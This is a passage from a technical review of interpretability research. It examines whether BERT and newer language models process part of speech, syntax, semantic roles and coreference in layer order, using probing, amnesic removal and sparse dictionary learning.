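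Niu and colleagues instead used a measure that doesn't depend on the spacing between layers. For each task, they ranked BERT-large's 24 layers by gain and compared that ranking with the layer order, again using Kendall's τ. A high value means that the gains shrink steadily with depth. Part of speech has the highest value (0.659) and relations the lowest (0.261), and the values still follow the pipeline order fairly well (r = −0.793, p = 0.02). But coreference (0.428) comes out slightly shallower than constituents (0.413), which contradicts the claim that coreference is last among the classical stages. Ranking also has a weakness, because most layers add very little and the noise between two tiny gains counts as much as the difference between two large ones. The disagreement over coreference shows that its position depends on the measure, but it isn't strong evidence for a particular alternative.

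### GridLoc

The mixing weights of Tenney and colleagues are the same for every sentence, so they can't show whether different sentences need different layers. Niu and colleagues built a probe called GridLoc to test this. Within each layer, a small recurrent network processes the tokens in sequence and assigns each a weight, and the weighted sum becomes that layer's summary of the sentence. GridLoc then combines the 12 summaries using weights that depend on the sentence, and a classifier predicts the label from the result. After training, researchers can inspect both sets of weights to see which tokens mattered at each layer and which layers mattered for each sentence.

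The GridLoc experiment covered the ten SentEval tasks with BERT-base, using 20 random seeds and recording 30 epochs (passes through the training data) for each, which gives 600 observations per task. The top-weighted layers correlate moderately with the order of surface, syntax and semantics (τ = 0.503), but again most of this comes from the surface tasks, and τ falls to 0.134 without them. This agrees with the reanalysis of the SentEval scores. It is better evidence that these syntactic and semantic tasks don't separate by layer, because it uses a different probe and many more runs.

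The layer weights were also unstable. In the task of spotting two swapped words, the layer with the highest weight varied between sentences with a standard deviation of 2.16 layers under one seed and 0.78 under another. Only one of the two seeds produced a group of sentences that relied on layer 12. In one run, the average weights settled only after about 15 epochs.

BERT is frozen in all of these runs, so the differences between seeds must come from the probe. This is a problem for any depth measure based on learned weights, because neighbouring layers of the residual stream often contain nearly the same information, and a probe can get the same accuracy by relying on any of them. Differences between sentences might reflect something real about BERT, but to establish that, probes trained with different seeds would have to rely on the same layers for the same sentences.

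The token weights were much steadier. For nearly every sentence, GridLoc gave the most weight to the same token at every layer, and the choice made linguistic sense. It chose the verb or its ending for tense, the subject noun for the number of the subject, and the conjunction for swapped clauses. Parse tree depth was the exception, with GridLoc relying on different words at different layers. Prepositions got their highest weight at layer 3.2 on average, verbs at 5.0 and nouns at 7.3. Niu and colleagues don't know how this relates to tree depth, but if the pattern holds, words from the same stage of the pipeline can become useful several layers apart, which counts against treating "part of speech" as a single stage with one position.

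### Distance between words

Slobodkin and colleagues accept the 2019 measurements but dispute their cause. A task may have a late expected layer because it is semantic, or because its examples involve words that are far apart. They call this distance the context length. For a pair of spans, it runs from the start of the earlier span to the end of the later one, and for a single span it is the span's length. They treat context length as a mediator, a variable through which the choice of task affects the expected layer.

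Jawahar and colleagues had already found signs of such an effect within a single task. They masked a verb and trained a classifier to predict from its vector whether it should be singular or plural. When no noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb, the score was 90.9 at layer 1 and rose by only about five points in later layers. With one such noun, as in "the keys to the cabinet are", the score was 40.4 at layer 1 and reached 75.7 at layer 8. With three or four, layer 9 scored best. The classifier predicts the same property in every case, so the classical pipeline order gives no reason to expect the easy and hard cases to be handled at different depths.

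Slobodkin and colleagues trained probes for seven of the eight edge-probing tasks (all but part of speech) on BERT-base, then divided the test examples by context length and computed the expected layer for each group. For dependencies, semantic roles, coreference and relations, the expected layer rose as they included longer examples. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities in every group. But when a test set contained only dependencies of length 9 or more and entities of length 3 to 5, dependencies had the higher expected layer.

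Invented numbers show how this can happen.

| Task (invented numbers) | Expected layer, short | Expected layer, long | Share of short examples | Expected layer overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 2 | 6 | 20% | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.2 |
| Entities | 3 | 7 | 90% | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 7 = 3.4 |

Dependencies come one layer earlier than entities among short examples and one layer earlier among long ones. Overall they seem to come 1.8 layers later, because most of the dependencies are long and most of the entities short. (The averaging assumes that short and long examples gain equally from BERT's context. If they don't, the group with the larger gain counts for more.)

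The remedy is to give both tasks the same mix of lengths. Slobodkin and colleagues use a quantity from causal statistics called the natural direct effect. For tasks $t_1$ and $t_2$ and context lengths $c$, it is

$$\text{NDE}_{t_1 \to t_2} = \sum_c \left( E[\ell \mid c, t_2] - E[\ell \mid c, t_1] \right) P(c \mid t_1)$$

where $E[\ell \mid c, t]$ is the expected layer of task $t$ at length $c$, and $P(c \mid t_1)$ is the share of the first task's examples that have this length. In the invented table, with dependencies as $t_1$, this gives 0.2 × (3 − 2) + 0.8 × (7 − 6) = 1. Entities come one layer later, as they do in each group. On the real data, the correction increased one gap between tasks to more than 50 times its original size, a change of 1.24 layers, and reduced another by 86%. Some pairs changed places.

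By choosing a different mix of lengths for each task, Slobodkin and colleagues could obtain 196 different rankings of the seven tasks, including one that puts entities after both semantic roles and relations. This is a serious problem for a claim about the exact order. But seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so about 96% of the rankings cannot be produced by any choice of test examples, and many of the 196 require mixes of lengths that no ordinary dataset would have.

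For the pair in the example, entities and dependencies, controlling for length supports the pipeline order. Entities appeared too early in the 2019 results, but when examples of equal length are compared, they come after dependencies, as in the classical order. The study casts much more doubt on inferring the type of processing from layer depth than on the order as a whole.

Context length is also an imperfect measure of how much context an example needs. The entity "toronto" in the baseball sentence has the shortest possible context length, yet only words elsewhere in the sentence identify it as a team. For tasks with a single span, controlling for context length may therefore leave much of the variation in difficulty it is supposed to remove.

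### Dutch, multilingual BERT and seven other languages

If the order came from quirks of one English model or its datasets, it should not appear in other models and datasets. de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, repeated the experiment on Dutch text with two 12-layer models: BERTje, which is trained on Dutch, and multilingual BERT, which is trained on 104 languages. They probed for part of speech, dependencies, entities and coreference. They used both a Wikipedia dataset and a news dataset for part of speech and dependencies, and the curves for the two sources were mostly the same.

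Both models roughly reproduced the English order. The probes relied most on layers 5 to 9, and on earlier layers in multilingual BERT than in BERTje for every task, so a task's linguistic type doesn't fix its position relative to the top of the model. De Vries and colleagues suggest that multilingual BERT has to start converting its vectors back into specific tokens sooner because its vocabulary covers so many languages. The entity result is again fragile because accuracy started at 97.9% and never exceeded 99.1%, so the depth estimate rests on an improvement of about one percentage point.

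De Vries and colleagues then examined part-of-speech tagging with a separate probe for each layer. On 85% of the test words, all 26 probes (13 per model, counting layer 0) gave the right tag. Among the remaining 1,720 words, tagging of closed classes, such as pronouns and determiners, improved over roughly the first six layers and then stayed level. Nouns reached their best scores quickly and verbs took longer. Tagging of adjectives and adverbs got worse in the later layers, where both models increasingly confused nouns with adjectives.

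These patterns make "part of speech comes first" hard to state precisely. In Dutch, part of speech still comes before coreference on average, but some tags improve well into the middle of the model while others are already declining. The claim that BERT corrects its earlier labels also looks weaker. In "het Duitstalig taalgebied" (the German-language area), the BERTje probes tag "Duitstalig" correctly as an adjective in the lowest layers, wrongly as a proper noun at layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and correctly again at the top. De Vries and colleagues think the middle layers may emphasise the word's similarity in meaning to a name. A probe's label can therefore change because the vector emphasises something different, without the model correcting an error.

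The order is less robust in a comparison of seven monolingual BERTs, for Czech, English, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish and Turkish. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, argue that in a pipeline the important question is where information first appears, since later layers may just pass it on. They measured what layer $i$ adds to the layer directly below it:

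$$\text{gain}_i = \text{Acc}([h_i; h_{i-1}]) - \text{Acc}(h_{i-1})$$

The first term is the accuracy of a probe given the concatenated vectors of both layers, and the second is its accuracy given the lower layer's vector alone. Unlike a difference between two single-layer scores, this measure does not penalise a layer for dropping information that the previous layer had.

They chose pairs of tasks with an obvious expected order. One pair splits part-of-speech tagging into words with their most frequent tag and words with a rarer one, such as "run" used as a noun. Averaged over the seven models, the best single layer was 3.6 for the frequent tags and 6.1 for the rarer ones, as expected. Measured by the layer with the largest gain, the order was reversed, with 2.1 for the frequent tags and 1.3 for the rarer ones. This is probably because the word alone points to the wrong answer for a rarer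 tag, so the first bit of context helps a great deal. For both kinds of tag, about three quarters of all the gains came in the first three layers.

The tasks in the other pair are to predict the position of a word's grammatical head (its parent in the parse tree) and the position of the head's own head. The largest gains for these came at nearly the same depth on average (layers 2.1 and 2.0), though Kunz and Kuhlmann found the expected order when they compared how much the lowest layers contributed. Results also varied considerably between models, with the first layer supplying 44% of the gain on frequent tags in Finnish and none in German or Turkish. So the broad order carries over from English to Dutch, but finer claims about which of two related tasks comes first can depend on the language, the model and whether one looks for the first gain or the best score.

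### Predictions from every layer

All these results depend on trained probes. Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, used BERT's own output step instead. They masked 55,590 tokens of English web reviews one at a time and fed the vector from each layer of BERT-base directly into the part of the model that normally turns the final vector into a predicted word. Then they checked whether the prediction was the original word, or at least had the same part of speech.

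The expected layer, calculated with the formula of Tenney and colleagues, was 3.68 for a matching part of speech and 5.22 for a matching word. When BERT had to fill the gap in "they fixed my [blank] doors", layer 3 produced mostly adjectives such as "new" and "old", while the last layer produced mostly nouns, with "car" first and the original "garage" second. These results are good support for a limited version of the pipeline claim, in which a word's general category becomes available before its specific content.

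Aoyama and Schneider's result supports the full pipeline less well, because predicting the right word is a different task from identifying semantic roles or coreference. The order is also partly built in, since a prediction that matches the word nearly always matches its part of speech too. The expected layer for part of speech again varies more between types of word than it differs from the expected layer for the word itself. It was 1.80 for particles (such as the "to" in "to go"), 2.16 for determiners and 6.68 for proper nouns. Aoyama and Schneider add that BERT wasn't trained to make predictions from its intermediate layers, so a wrong prediction at layer 3 doesn't prove that the information is missing there.

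### Removing part of speech from the layers

None of this shows whether BERT uses a property at the layer where it is readable. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this by removing the property and measuring how much worse BERT predicted words.

They removed it with a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). First, they trained a linear probe to predict the property. Such a probe has a direction $w$ for each label, and the calculation

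$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

removes everything that the vector $h$ contains along that direction. A single round isn't enough, because a new probe can usually find other directions that still predict the property. So they trained another probe on the cleaned vectors, removed its directions too, and continued until a probe could do no more than about one point better than always guessing the most common label.

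Any damage to the vectors could hurt BERT's performance, so the study used two controls. One removed the same number of directions, chosen at random. The other supplied the correct labels as extra input and retrained the output step, to test whether the loss of label information explained the drop in performance.

At the final layer, with all words visible, BERT reproduced 94.1% of the words. Removing coarse part-of-speech information (12 tags) reduced this to 61.9%, while random removal reduced it only to 89.7%. Removing information about phrase boundaries changed almost nothing, although a probe could predict them with 83–85% accuracy. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had no detectable relation to how much removing a property lowered BERT's accuracy (p = 0.871).

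Elazar and colleagues then removed properties from one layer at a time and let the remaining layers run. They did this with the target word visible, as in the 2019 probes, and again with it masked, as in BERT's training. The results for coarse part of speech were very different between the two conditions.

| Input | Where a probe could read it | Where removal hurt word prediction most |
|---|---|---|
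| Target word visible | At every layer, above 80% | Layer 11, by 41 points more than random removal |
| Target word masked | Accurately only towards the last layers | Layer 3 and its neighbours, and also layer 12 |

With the word visible, BERT may first use part of speech much earlier than the peak at layer 11, although the result seems to contradict the claim that part of speech comes first. BERT can repair an early deletion because the word is still in the input, and later layers can work out its part of speech again if enough of them remain. After a removal in the first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of the tags, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. After a removal in the upper layers, the loss was 17 to 46 points. Only one layer remains after layer 11, so the peak there may mark the last point at which the damage is hard to repair.

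When the word is masked, BERT has much more difficulty recovering the deleted part-of-speech information. After a removal at layer 2, probes on later layers recovered at most 42% of the tags, compared with 32% from always guessing the most common tag. Early deletion matters in this condition, most of all around layer 3. This is the best causal evidence for an early part-of-speech stage, and it comes from the condition BERT was mainly trained on. Probe accuracy is misleading here, since it becomes high only at much later layers. Partial information about the category, such as "probably a function word", may be enough to guide the layers above.

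The effect also depends on the type of word. Removing coarse part-of-speech information at the final layer reduced correct predictions of masked conjunctions from 78% to 4% and of determiners from 82% to 17%, but of nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT began to predict content words in place of function words, such as "rotate" for "and". Part of speech narrows the choice to a few words when the gap needs a determiner, but leaves thousands when it needs a noun.

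With masked input, entities mattered most at layer 4 and phrase boundaries at layers 5 to 7. Part of speech therefore comes first, as it does in the classical order, but entities come before phrases, which reverses that order. Elazar and colleagues did not test semantic roles or coreference, so removal experiments of this kind neither support nor refute the claims that syntax precedes semantics and that coreference comes last.

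The main criticism of these results is that INLP removes most of the vector. With the word visible, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 585 directions from vectors of 768 numbers to erase fine-grained part of speech (45 tags), and 738 to erase dependencies. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and compared INLP with two methods that remove fewer directions. For each label, mean projection removes only the direction between the average vector of the words with that label and the average of all the others. LEACE, a related method, is mathematically guaranteed to leave no linear information about the label. For coarse part of speech, both methods remove only 12 directions, while INLP removed 240.

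The table shows BERT's word accuracy after each removal, with the result of random removal in brackets. Without any removal it is 94.1%.

| Method | Coarse part of speech | Fine part of speech | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, Elazar and colleagues | 61.9 (89.7) | 12.3 (56.5) | 7.1 (12.3) |
| INLP, rerun | 73.0 (90.2) | 14.6 (4.9) | 8.7 (4.7) |
| Mean projection | 86.9 (94.1) | 65.4 (93.9) | 79.5 (94.0) |
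| LEACE | 90.2 (94.0) | 71.0 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |

In the rerun, removing random directions did more damage than using INLP to remove fine part of speech or dependencies, so INLP gave no evidence that BERT uses these two properties. With mean projection and LEACE, the targeted removal was always more damaging than the random one, and giving the labels back restored nearly all of the accuracy. BERT therefore does use these properties, but the effect is much smaller than it first seemed. For coarse part of speech, the loss is between 4 and 7 points, compared with 32 under INLP. With masked input, it is between 7 and 8 points, compared with 24 under INLP.

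The peaks at layers 3 and 11 come from INLP. Elazar and colleagues subtracted the effect of random removal, which corrects for some of the collateral damage, but the rerun shows that this control can vary a lot between runs. Repeating the analysis layer by layer with mean projection on masked input would take little compute and would settle whether BERT really depends on part of speech around layer 3.

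## The same kind of probing applied to newer language models

If the results from a sparse dictionary for Llama differ from those of the 2019 BERT probes, the cause could be the model rather than the method. Running the old method on newer models is one way to separate the two. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) trained probes on every layer of 25 models, from BERT to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

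### Two versions of one paper

In October 2025, Li and Subramani posted a version of this work titled *Echoes of BERT*. It covered eight tasks and reported that the classical order still holds in modern models, with parts of speech and dependencies in the early layers, entities and semantic roles in the middle layers, and coreference and relations in the later ones.

Li and Subramani (2026) published a much narrower version in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. It covers only lexical identity (which dictionary word a token belongs to) and inflection (grammatical forms such as plural or past tense).

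The published paper leaves out the other tasks. This doesn't refute the earlier findings about them, but it means the paper isn't evidence that the pipeline persists in Llama or Qwen.

### How the probes work

In the published version, Li and Subramani tested whether a layer groups "walked" with "walk", a form of the same word, or with "jumped", which has the same ending. They took labelled sentences in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts annotated with grammatical structure. They ran each sentence through a model and recorded the residual stream at the target word in every layer. If the model had split the word into several tokens, they used the last one, because in a decoder it is the only one of them that can contain information from the whole word.

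They trained two probes per layer. The linear one is a ridge regression, whose weights come from a single formula:

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

Each row of $X$ is one word's vector. The matching row of $Y$ has a 1 in the column of the correct label and zeros elsewhere, and $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. The nonlinear probe is a small network with 64 hidden units:

$$\hat{Y} = \text{softmax}\left(\text{ReLU}(XW_1)\,W_2\right)$$

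ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. If the nonlinear probe does much better than the linear one, the layer contains the property in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

Each probe uses a single layer, as most sparse autoencoders do, whereas the 2019 probes combined several. The curves therefore show how much information a probe can recover from each layer. This includes information available from the word alone in the lowest layers, which the expected layer measure excludes.

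### Word identity fades and inflection stays

In English, the linear probe identifies the lexeme (the dictionary word) with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers, but less accurately as depth increases. Li and Subramani plotted accuracy against relative depth because the models have between 12 and 48 layers. Accuracy falls most steeply in the three encoders (two sizes of BERT, and DeBERTa, a later model of the same type). It falls more gradually in decoders with fewer than 5 billion parameters, and larger decoders keep the most accuracy.

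Inflection hardly changes. The linear probe's accuracy in English stays near 0.9 to 1.0 at every depth, in encoders and decoders alike.

The other languages show the same contrast to different degrees. Lexeme accuracy drops from 0.95 to 0.25 in Turkish, but stays between 0.6 and 0.8 in the later layers for Russian and Chinese. Inflection accuracy is above 0.9 at most depths in every language except Turkish, where it is between 0.8 and 0.9. None of the models for these five languages is an encoder like BERT, so we can compare the two types directly only in English.

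The steep fall in the encoders is surprising, because Voita and colleagues had found that a fill-in-the-blank model recovers a token's identity in its top layers while a next-word model keeps losing it. That suggests encoders should end up with more information about the token. One possible explanation is the width of the vectors. BERT's have 768 or 1,024 numbers and Llama-3.1-8B's have 4,096, so a linear probe on Llama has many more weights for telling words apart. BERT-base and GPT-2 Small would be a fairer comparison, since both have 12 layers and 768-number vectors, but the averages for whole groups of models don't show it separately.

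Li and Subramani point out another difficulty. There are far more lexemes than inflectional categories, and rare words account for most of the errors, so the contrast could arise partly because identifying lexemes is a harder task. Their results from different stages of training address this well. In OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, two models with public intermediate versions, lexeme accuracy is highest early in training and tends to fall as training continues. The task is equally hard at every stage, so its difficulty can't explain that fall, and the models must be learning to replace information about the word.

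### What the lexeme probe reads

Li and Subramani also gave each word form a random label, trained the same probes on those labels, and subtracted the resulting accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference, which they call selectivity, is 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection but close to zero for lexemes. This changes how one should read the lexeme curve, because the probes predicted random labels about as accurately as they predicted lexemes.

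A probe that can recognise the form "walked" can learn to assign it to the lexeme "walk" just as easily as to an arbitrary label. The high accuracy in early layers is therefore evidence that the exact word form can be decoded from those layers, but only weak evidence that the model groups "walk" with "walked".

During training, lexeme selectivity gradually rises even as lexeme accuracy falls. In an invented example, if accuracy fell from 0.80 to 0.70 while selectivity rose from 0.02 to 0.08, accuracy on the random labels, which is the difference between the two, must have fallen from 0.78 to 0.62. The probe is losing its ability to recognise exact forms faster than its ability to recognise lexemes, so more of the remaining accuracy may come from information about the word rather than its spelling.

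Li and Subramani also conclude that lexical identity becomes increasingly nonlinear with depth, but their evidence for this is weaker. At most depths the nonlinear probe is only slightly more accurate than the linear probe, and its selectivity is lower. It also compresses each vector into 64 hidden units before classifying it as one of many lexemes, so it may miss nonlinear information that a wider network would find.

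### Where the inflection result stops

The flat inflection curve is weak evidence about the pipeline order. In English, the ending of "walked" usually shows the tense, so a probe can succeed in the lowest layers without any context. Forms with more than one function, such as "put", which can be present or past, would be more informative, but Li and Subramani didn't examine them separately. A curve for those words alone could rise with depth even though the overall curve is flat.

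They compared the residual stream with the attention outputs added to it. In the middle layers, lexeme accuracy was roughly 0.2 to 0.4 on the attention outputs and 0.6 to 0.9 on the residual stream. For inflection, the attention outputs did much better (0.7 to 1.0) but still scored below the residual stream. We would expect these gaps if much of the readable information in a late layer comes from earlier layers.

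Li and Subramani also tried to change a word's inflection. To turn "jumped" into "jumping", they took the difference between the average vectors of the two forms, multiplied it by a chosen strength, and added it to the word's vector. In most models, even a moderate strength changed the label that the linear probe assigned. They acknowledge that this test doesn't show whether the edit would change what the model writes.

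The edits worked less well in models whose middle layers are strongly compressed, although probes remained accurate there. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few directions account for 90 or 95% of the variation in the middle layers. This compression appears to come from a few enormous values. The largest activations reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

Probes and sparse autoencoders could disagree within a single model if a few directions contain nearly all the variation in its vectors. An autoencoder's loss penalises squared reconstruction error, so a dictionary can score well while neglecting the small directions that mark tense or number. A probe would still find those directions because it is trained on labels for those properties. Rescaling the vectors or leaving out the extreme tokens should reduce the problem, but dictionaries from Qwen and Llama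 should still be compared with care.

### Semantic roles in decoders

Semantic roles are a stronger test of the pipeline than word endings because they depend on the rest of the sentence. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small decoders on Wikipedia text. They gave each model a question such as "Who took a walk?", followed by a sentence containing the answer. A linear probe had to mark the answer's first and last tokens. This task is harder than edge probing, which supplies the phrases.

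The table shows F1 scores for models of four sizes, given in millions of parameters without embeddings. F1 here measures the overlap between the marked phrase and the correct one.

| Condition | 0.4 | 3.2 | 18.9 | 56.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 24.2 | 25.3 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Trained layers, frozen | 36.4 | 39.6 | 43.6 | 44.7 |
| Whole model retrained on the task | 44.6 | 53.3 | 63.8 | 65.8 |

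Learning to predict the next word adds 12 to 19 points over untrained layers, so the models acquire some information about roles without any role labels. The models were not completely frozen, however. Griffiths and Musolesi let the starting vectors of the tokens adapt to the task, because the models had never seen the marker used to separate a question from a sentence. When they let only the marker's vector and the probe adapt, the benefit of pretraining was statistically significant only in the two larger models. Probes trained on single, unaltered layers with just 500 examples reached an F1 of 10 to 26%.

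Each token in a decoder can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the probe has to label "The dog" in "The dog took a long walk in the park" using representations computed before the model processes the verb. The retrained models have the same restriction, so even their scores may understate what a decoder represents by the end of the sentence.

Griffiths and Musolesi extended their analysis to GPT-2 and Pythia, and the best layer for semantic roles varied widely. It was 92% of the way up GPT-2 Small and 71% of the way up GPT-2 Medium, but only 17%, 33% and 42% of the way up three Pythia models. All five are decoders trained to predict the next word, so neither the direction of attention nor the training task can explain the spread. In BERT-large, the expected layer for semantic roles was about 27% of the way up and the centre of gravity about 57%, though neither measure is equivalent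 to a best layer. The range from 17% to 92% makes a standard depth for semantic roles in decoders unlikely.

Removing individual neurons gave no clearer location. Neurons selective for particular roles were concentrated in the first two layers of the four small models. Disabling the neurons selective for the one who acts, before retraining on the task, lowered the score for that role by 2.9 points in the smallest model and raised it by 14.4 in the largest. The smallest model could not have lost more than 2.9 points, and each figure comes from one training run. But Griffiths and Musolesi also found that larger models depended less on these neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia, using five runs each. They attribute this to redundant or interfering representations in larger models.

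### Syntax, word meaning and discourse

*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review of 147 probing studies, found that 85% of them recovered syntactic information. Li and Subramani cite work by He and colleagues, who used pairs of minimally different sentences and found syntactic structure in the first third of GPT-2's layers. Features on the border between syntax and meaning were harder to detect. The GPT-2 result is at least compatible with syntax coming early, as in BERT.

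Word meaning fits the old order less well. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) describes an experiment by Liu and colleagues that tested how well each of Llama-2's 32 layers could be used to tell whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. The results peaked around layers 6 to 8, about a quarter of the way up or less, whereas in encoders later layers are typically more informative. A decoder like Llama-2 may need to determine the current word's sense early because its later layers have to predict the next word.

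Discourse information, which would be expected to appear last, isn't confined to the top layers either. *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set* (2025) examined how decoders represent relations between parts of a text, such as cause or contrast. The probe's weights indicated that early layers were crucial, and they rose again at layers 30 to 38. As with BERT's mixing weights, the layers with high weights may not be the ones where the model computes the relation.

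These results agree less than some recent work suggests. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) refers to an emerging consensus that language models process syntax before semantics, and partially confirms that order with geometric methods. But the probing studies it lists include one by Niu and colleagues, who disputed that order in BERT, and one by Li and Subramani, whose published version doesn't test it.

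It is also unclear how much the models rely on the syntax that probes find. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 32 open-weight models and found that syntactic features extracted by probes did not predict how well the models did on targeted tests of English grammar.

### What carries over from BERT

The best-supported pattern across these models is that information about word identity is lost in deeper layers while information about inflection remains stable. The same probes show this in BERT, GPT-2 and decoders with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It also fits Jawahar and colleagues' finding that it is harder to tell which words a sentence contains from BERT's upper layers.

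Models with similar curves can still differ in how readable their vectors are. In *Holmes*, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues applied the same linear probes to 59 models and found that decoders lagged behind encoders. Even decoders with 70 billion parameters represented words less stably than encoders with 110 million. However, the study probed only the last layer, which puts decoders at a disadvantage if that layer mostly encodes information about the next word.

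The evidence for a shared order of syntax, semantic roles and coreference is much weaker. Some evidence places syntax early in decoders, but the best layer for semantic roles differs too much between GPT-2 and Pythia to confirm that roles come next. The claim that coreference comes last in modern decoders rests on the October 2025 version of Li and Subramani's paper. Repeating the eight edge-probing tasks on the matched encoders and decoders that Weller and colleagues released would test the whole order more cleanly.

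Linear probes can still recover grammatical form, such as tense and number, from late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. So if a sparse autoencoder trained on one of these layers had few latents for tense or number, that would not mean the layer had lost the information.

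## A sparse dictionary trained on BERT itself

The most direct way to compare probes with sparse dictionaries is to apply both to the same model. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) learned a sparse dictionary for the 12-layer BERT, one of the two models that Tenney and colleagues had probed. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes this work as one of a few forerunners.

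Yun and colleagues objected that probes can only confirm structure researchers already expect, and that it is hard to tell from them where in the model this structure arises. Their dictionary finds patterns that nobody would have thought to probe for, but it is less helpful for locating structure. It separates different uses of the same word in the early layers and picks out phrase patterns from the middle layers on. This is compatible with the 2019 order, but few of the latents they describe correspond to a stage of the classical pipeline.

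### Sparse coding without an encoder

The method approximates each of BERT's vectors $x$ as

$$x = \Phi\alpha + \epsilon, \qquad \alpha \geq 0$$

The columns of $\Phi$ are the dictionary's directions, $\alpha$ holds their activations, most of which are zero, and $\epsilon$ is the remaining error. Yun and colleagues call the columns "transformer factors". In this report's terminology they are latents, and they add up to the vector in the same way as an SAE's latents.

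The difference is in how one finds the activations. An SAE has an encoder, which computes them in a single step. Sparse coding has none, and solves a small optimisation problem for every vector:

$$\alpha(x) = \arg\min_{\alpha \geq 0} \|x - \Phi\alpha\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\alpha\|_1$$

The solver is slow, taking up to 1,000 steps per vector, but it finds the best activations for a given dictionary, which an encoder only approximates. Yun and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.03 to 3 and settled on 0.27. Training alternated between finding the activations for 200 vectors and slightly adjusting the dictionary. Processing 40 million vectors took 200,000 rounds, or about two days on one consumer graphics card.

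They also gave frequent words less weight, so that "the" and "a" would not dominate the dictionary. This is sensible if the aim is to find interesting patterns, but it means that the number of latents of each kind depends partly on how they chose to weight words.

### One dictionary for twelve layers

Yun and colleagues pooled the vectors from all layers and learned a single dictionary for them. Since the residual stream carries layer 3's additions forward to layer 8, they expected the same directions to work for both layers.

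A shared dictionary makes it easy to follow a latent through the model. Latent 30 is the same direction at layers 2 and 8, so its activations there can be compared. With a separate SAE per layer, researchers must first work out which latents correspond. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Lerner, Balcells and colleagues matched latents in adjacent layers using statistical relationships between them. They found that many features pass through from the layer below, while others become more specialised or combine several earlier ones. According to *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), separate SAEs also take a lot of compute to train and often learn redundant features.

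A shared dictionary assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer. If BERT moved a property from one direction to another at layer 7, one latent would fade and another would appear, and a researcher could easily mistake this for the emergence of a new feature. BERT rescales the whole running vector after each addition, which makes such shifts more likely than if the layers only added to it.

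A later design called a crosscoder drops this assumption. With the constants left out, the version in *fmxcoders* (2026) computes

$$z = S\Big(\sum_{\ell} E_\ell\, x_\ell\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_\ell = D_\ell\, z$$

Here $S$ sets most of the entries to zero and leaves none negative. Each layer has its own encoder $E_\ell$ and decoder $D_\ell$, so a latent can point in a different direction at every layer, but it now has only one activation per token, shared by all the layers. A crosscoder could show, from the length of a latent's direction at each layer, that the latent matters more at layer 8 than at layer 2. It couldn't show the latent becoming more selective between those layers, which is the kind of change found in the best-known result from BERT's dictionary.

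### The importance score

To say where a latent $c$ emerges, Yun and colleagues averaged its 1,000 largest activations at each layer:

$$I_c^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{1000} \sum_{x \,\in\, \text{top 1000 at layer } \ell} \alpha_c(x)$$

They call this the importance score. Plotting it against depth gives one curve per latent. Latents whose curves peak in the early layers and then slowly decline usually stand for one use of one word. Most latents whose curves peak after layer 6 stand for patterns in phrases or in longer stretches of text. The dictionary helps reveal this regularity, which doesn't appear when the individual numbers in BERT's vectors are plotted the same way.

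Yun and colleagues concluded from the smooth curves that a strong early feature continues to the top layer with gradually declining weight. This doesn't follow from the importance scores, because the top 1,000 tokens may be different at every layer. For example, a latent could have an activation of 10 on one set of 1,000 tokens at layer 3 only, and on 1,000 other tokens at layer 4 only. Its importance score would be 10 at both layers, even though it doesn't stay active on any token from one layer to the next.

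Something like this happens in decoders. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained one SAE on all layers of several models, mainly from the Pythia family. They expected latents to switch on at some layer and stay on. Over 10 million tokens, many latents were active at several layers, but for a single token, a latent was often active at just one layer, which varied with the token. The variance over layers was about 100 times greater when they pooled the tokens than for a single token. Translating every layer into a common set of directions before training made little difference.

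This result does not automatically carry over to BERT. Lawson and colleagues allowed 32 active latents per vector, so a latent that weakens slightly can drop out altogether, whereas Yun and colleagues set no fixed number. The result is still a good reason to treat the importance score as a summary of where a latent is strongest in general, rather than a record of how long BERT keeps information about a particular word.

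### The latent for "left"

Latent 30 is the main example. At layer 0, the tokens that activate it most are instances of "left" in any use, including a left hand and a left halfback. At layer 2, most of the top tokens are verbs, and at layer 4, all of them are.

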